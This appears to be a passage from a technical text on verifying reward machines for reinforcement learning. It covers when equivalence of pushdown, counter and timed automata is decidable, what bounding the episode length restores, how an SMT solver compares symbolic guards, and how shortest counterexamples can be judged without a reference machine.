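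Equivalence is much harder. Seymour Ginsburg and Sheila Greibach raised the question for deterministic pushdown automata in 1966, and Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that it is decidable. The result carries over to simple pushdown reward machines that give no reward on silent moves, because a program can check, for each possible reward, whether both machines output it after exactly the same histories. The best known upper bound on the running time is a tower of exponentials, so decidability doesn't guarantee a usable tool. Equivalence is much easier to check for machines whose memory is a single counter. Stanislav Böhm, Stefan Göller and Petr Jančar proved in 2013 that if two such machines differ, they differ on a history whose length is polynomial in their size.

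A designer may instead want to know whether every history that a machine rewards also obeys some rule. If a finite automaton can express the rule, as it can for "no decoration is ever broken", a program can run the automaton alongside the pushdown machine and apply the same kind of search as in the 45-entry example to the pair. If the rule needs a stack of its own, no algorithm can answer the question in general, because two stacks can encode the run of any computer program.

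Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Minsky's result on two counters implies that a counting automaton can run any program in its counters and give a reward of 1 if the program stops. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every such automaton, whether that reward can occur. Equivalence is also undecidable, because comparing the automaton with one that never gives a reward would answer the same question. The automaton doesn't need silent moves, because it can perform one step of the program each time it reads a label. A person can still prove that a particular automaton is correct, and this is easy for the four-row automaton.

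Clocks are less of a problem. Rajeev Alur and David Dill proved in 1994 that sorting a timed automaton's clock settings into a finite number of groups, called regions, is enough to decide whether the automaton can reach a given state. Roy and colleagues later used regions for learning.

### What a bounded episode restores

If an episode has at most H steps and the automaton makes no silent moves, a program can unroll it into an ordinary machine and check that. With three states, two counters that rise by at most 1 per step and H = 1,000, there are at most 3 × 1,001² ≈ 3 million configurations, which a computer handles easily. With four counters there are about 3 trillion. If the automaton makes silent moves, they need a separate limit.

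The answer is also valid only up to the chosen length. The 21-state machine, which ignores any A after the tenth, matches the counting automaton on every history of up to 21 labels. The shortest history on which they differ has 22 labels (eleven A's, a B and ten C's), and there the 21-state machine gives the reward one C too early. A check with H = 20 would not detect the difference.

### What a solver can check

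A solver can check Krug and Neider's conditions of determinism and completeness, and it can also compare two symbolic reward machines. The comparison works as it does for ordinary machines, except that the program can't try every input, because there are infinitely many environment states. Instead, for each pair of machine states, it takes every pair of guards, one from each machine, and uses the solver to search for an environment state that satisfies both. If one exists and the rewards differ, the machines differ. Two machines with three states each and four guards per state require at most 9 × 16 = 144 solver queries.

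If one designer wrote "temperature ≥ 60" and another "temperature > 60", the solver returns 60, the only temperature at which the guards disagree. The same check can compare a learned threshold with the intended one. For x ≥ 6.3 and x ≥ 7, the solver might return x = 6.5. If the designer adds that x must be a whole number, the solver finds no difference, which is correct for the discrete office.

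The solver can choose any environment state at each step. Its counterexample may therefore have the agent jump across the building in one step, and a reward reported as reachable may be out of reach for a real agent. A designer can add the rules of movement as constraints for a fixed number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, the difficulty of counters returns, because quantities that the agent can raise, lower and test without limit can act as counters themselves.

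### Checking without a reference machine

All the equivalence checks need a second machine known to be correct, but a designer usually has only an intention, and a learner has only the rewards it observes. Velasquez and colleagues rely on ordinary training to expose errors in an inferred machine. They conjecture that checking the whole machine directly would improve their method, but leave this to future work.

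*NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates passages of a driving code, 273 words long on average, into temporal logic, and it uses human judgment to evaluate the translations. Because people took a long time to compare a formula with its source text, the evaluation turned each formula into a finite automaton and generated one of the shortest sequences of events that violates the formula. Three raters then judged whether that sequence breaks the written rule, and the majority decided. As *NeuroSTAR* acknowledges, one correct example doesn't show that the formula classifies every other sequence correctly, though raters could judge more examples, including permitted ones.

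The same idea works for the altered counting automaton. Its shortest rewarded history is A, B, which anybody who knows the task can see should earn nothing. A program can find that history by trying all label sequences in order of length. This works even for automata with two counters, because the search eventually reaches any reward that can occur. If no reward can occur, however, the search may never end, and by Turing's theorem no general method can tell when to stop.
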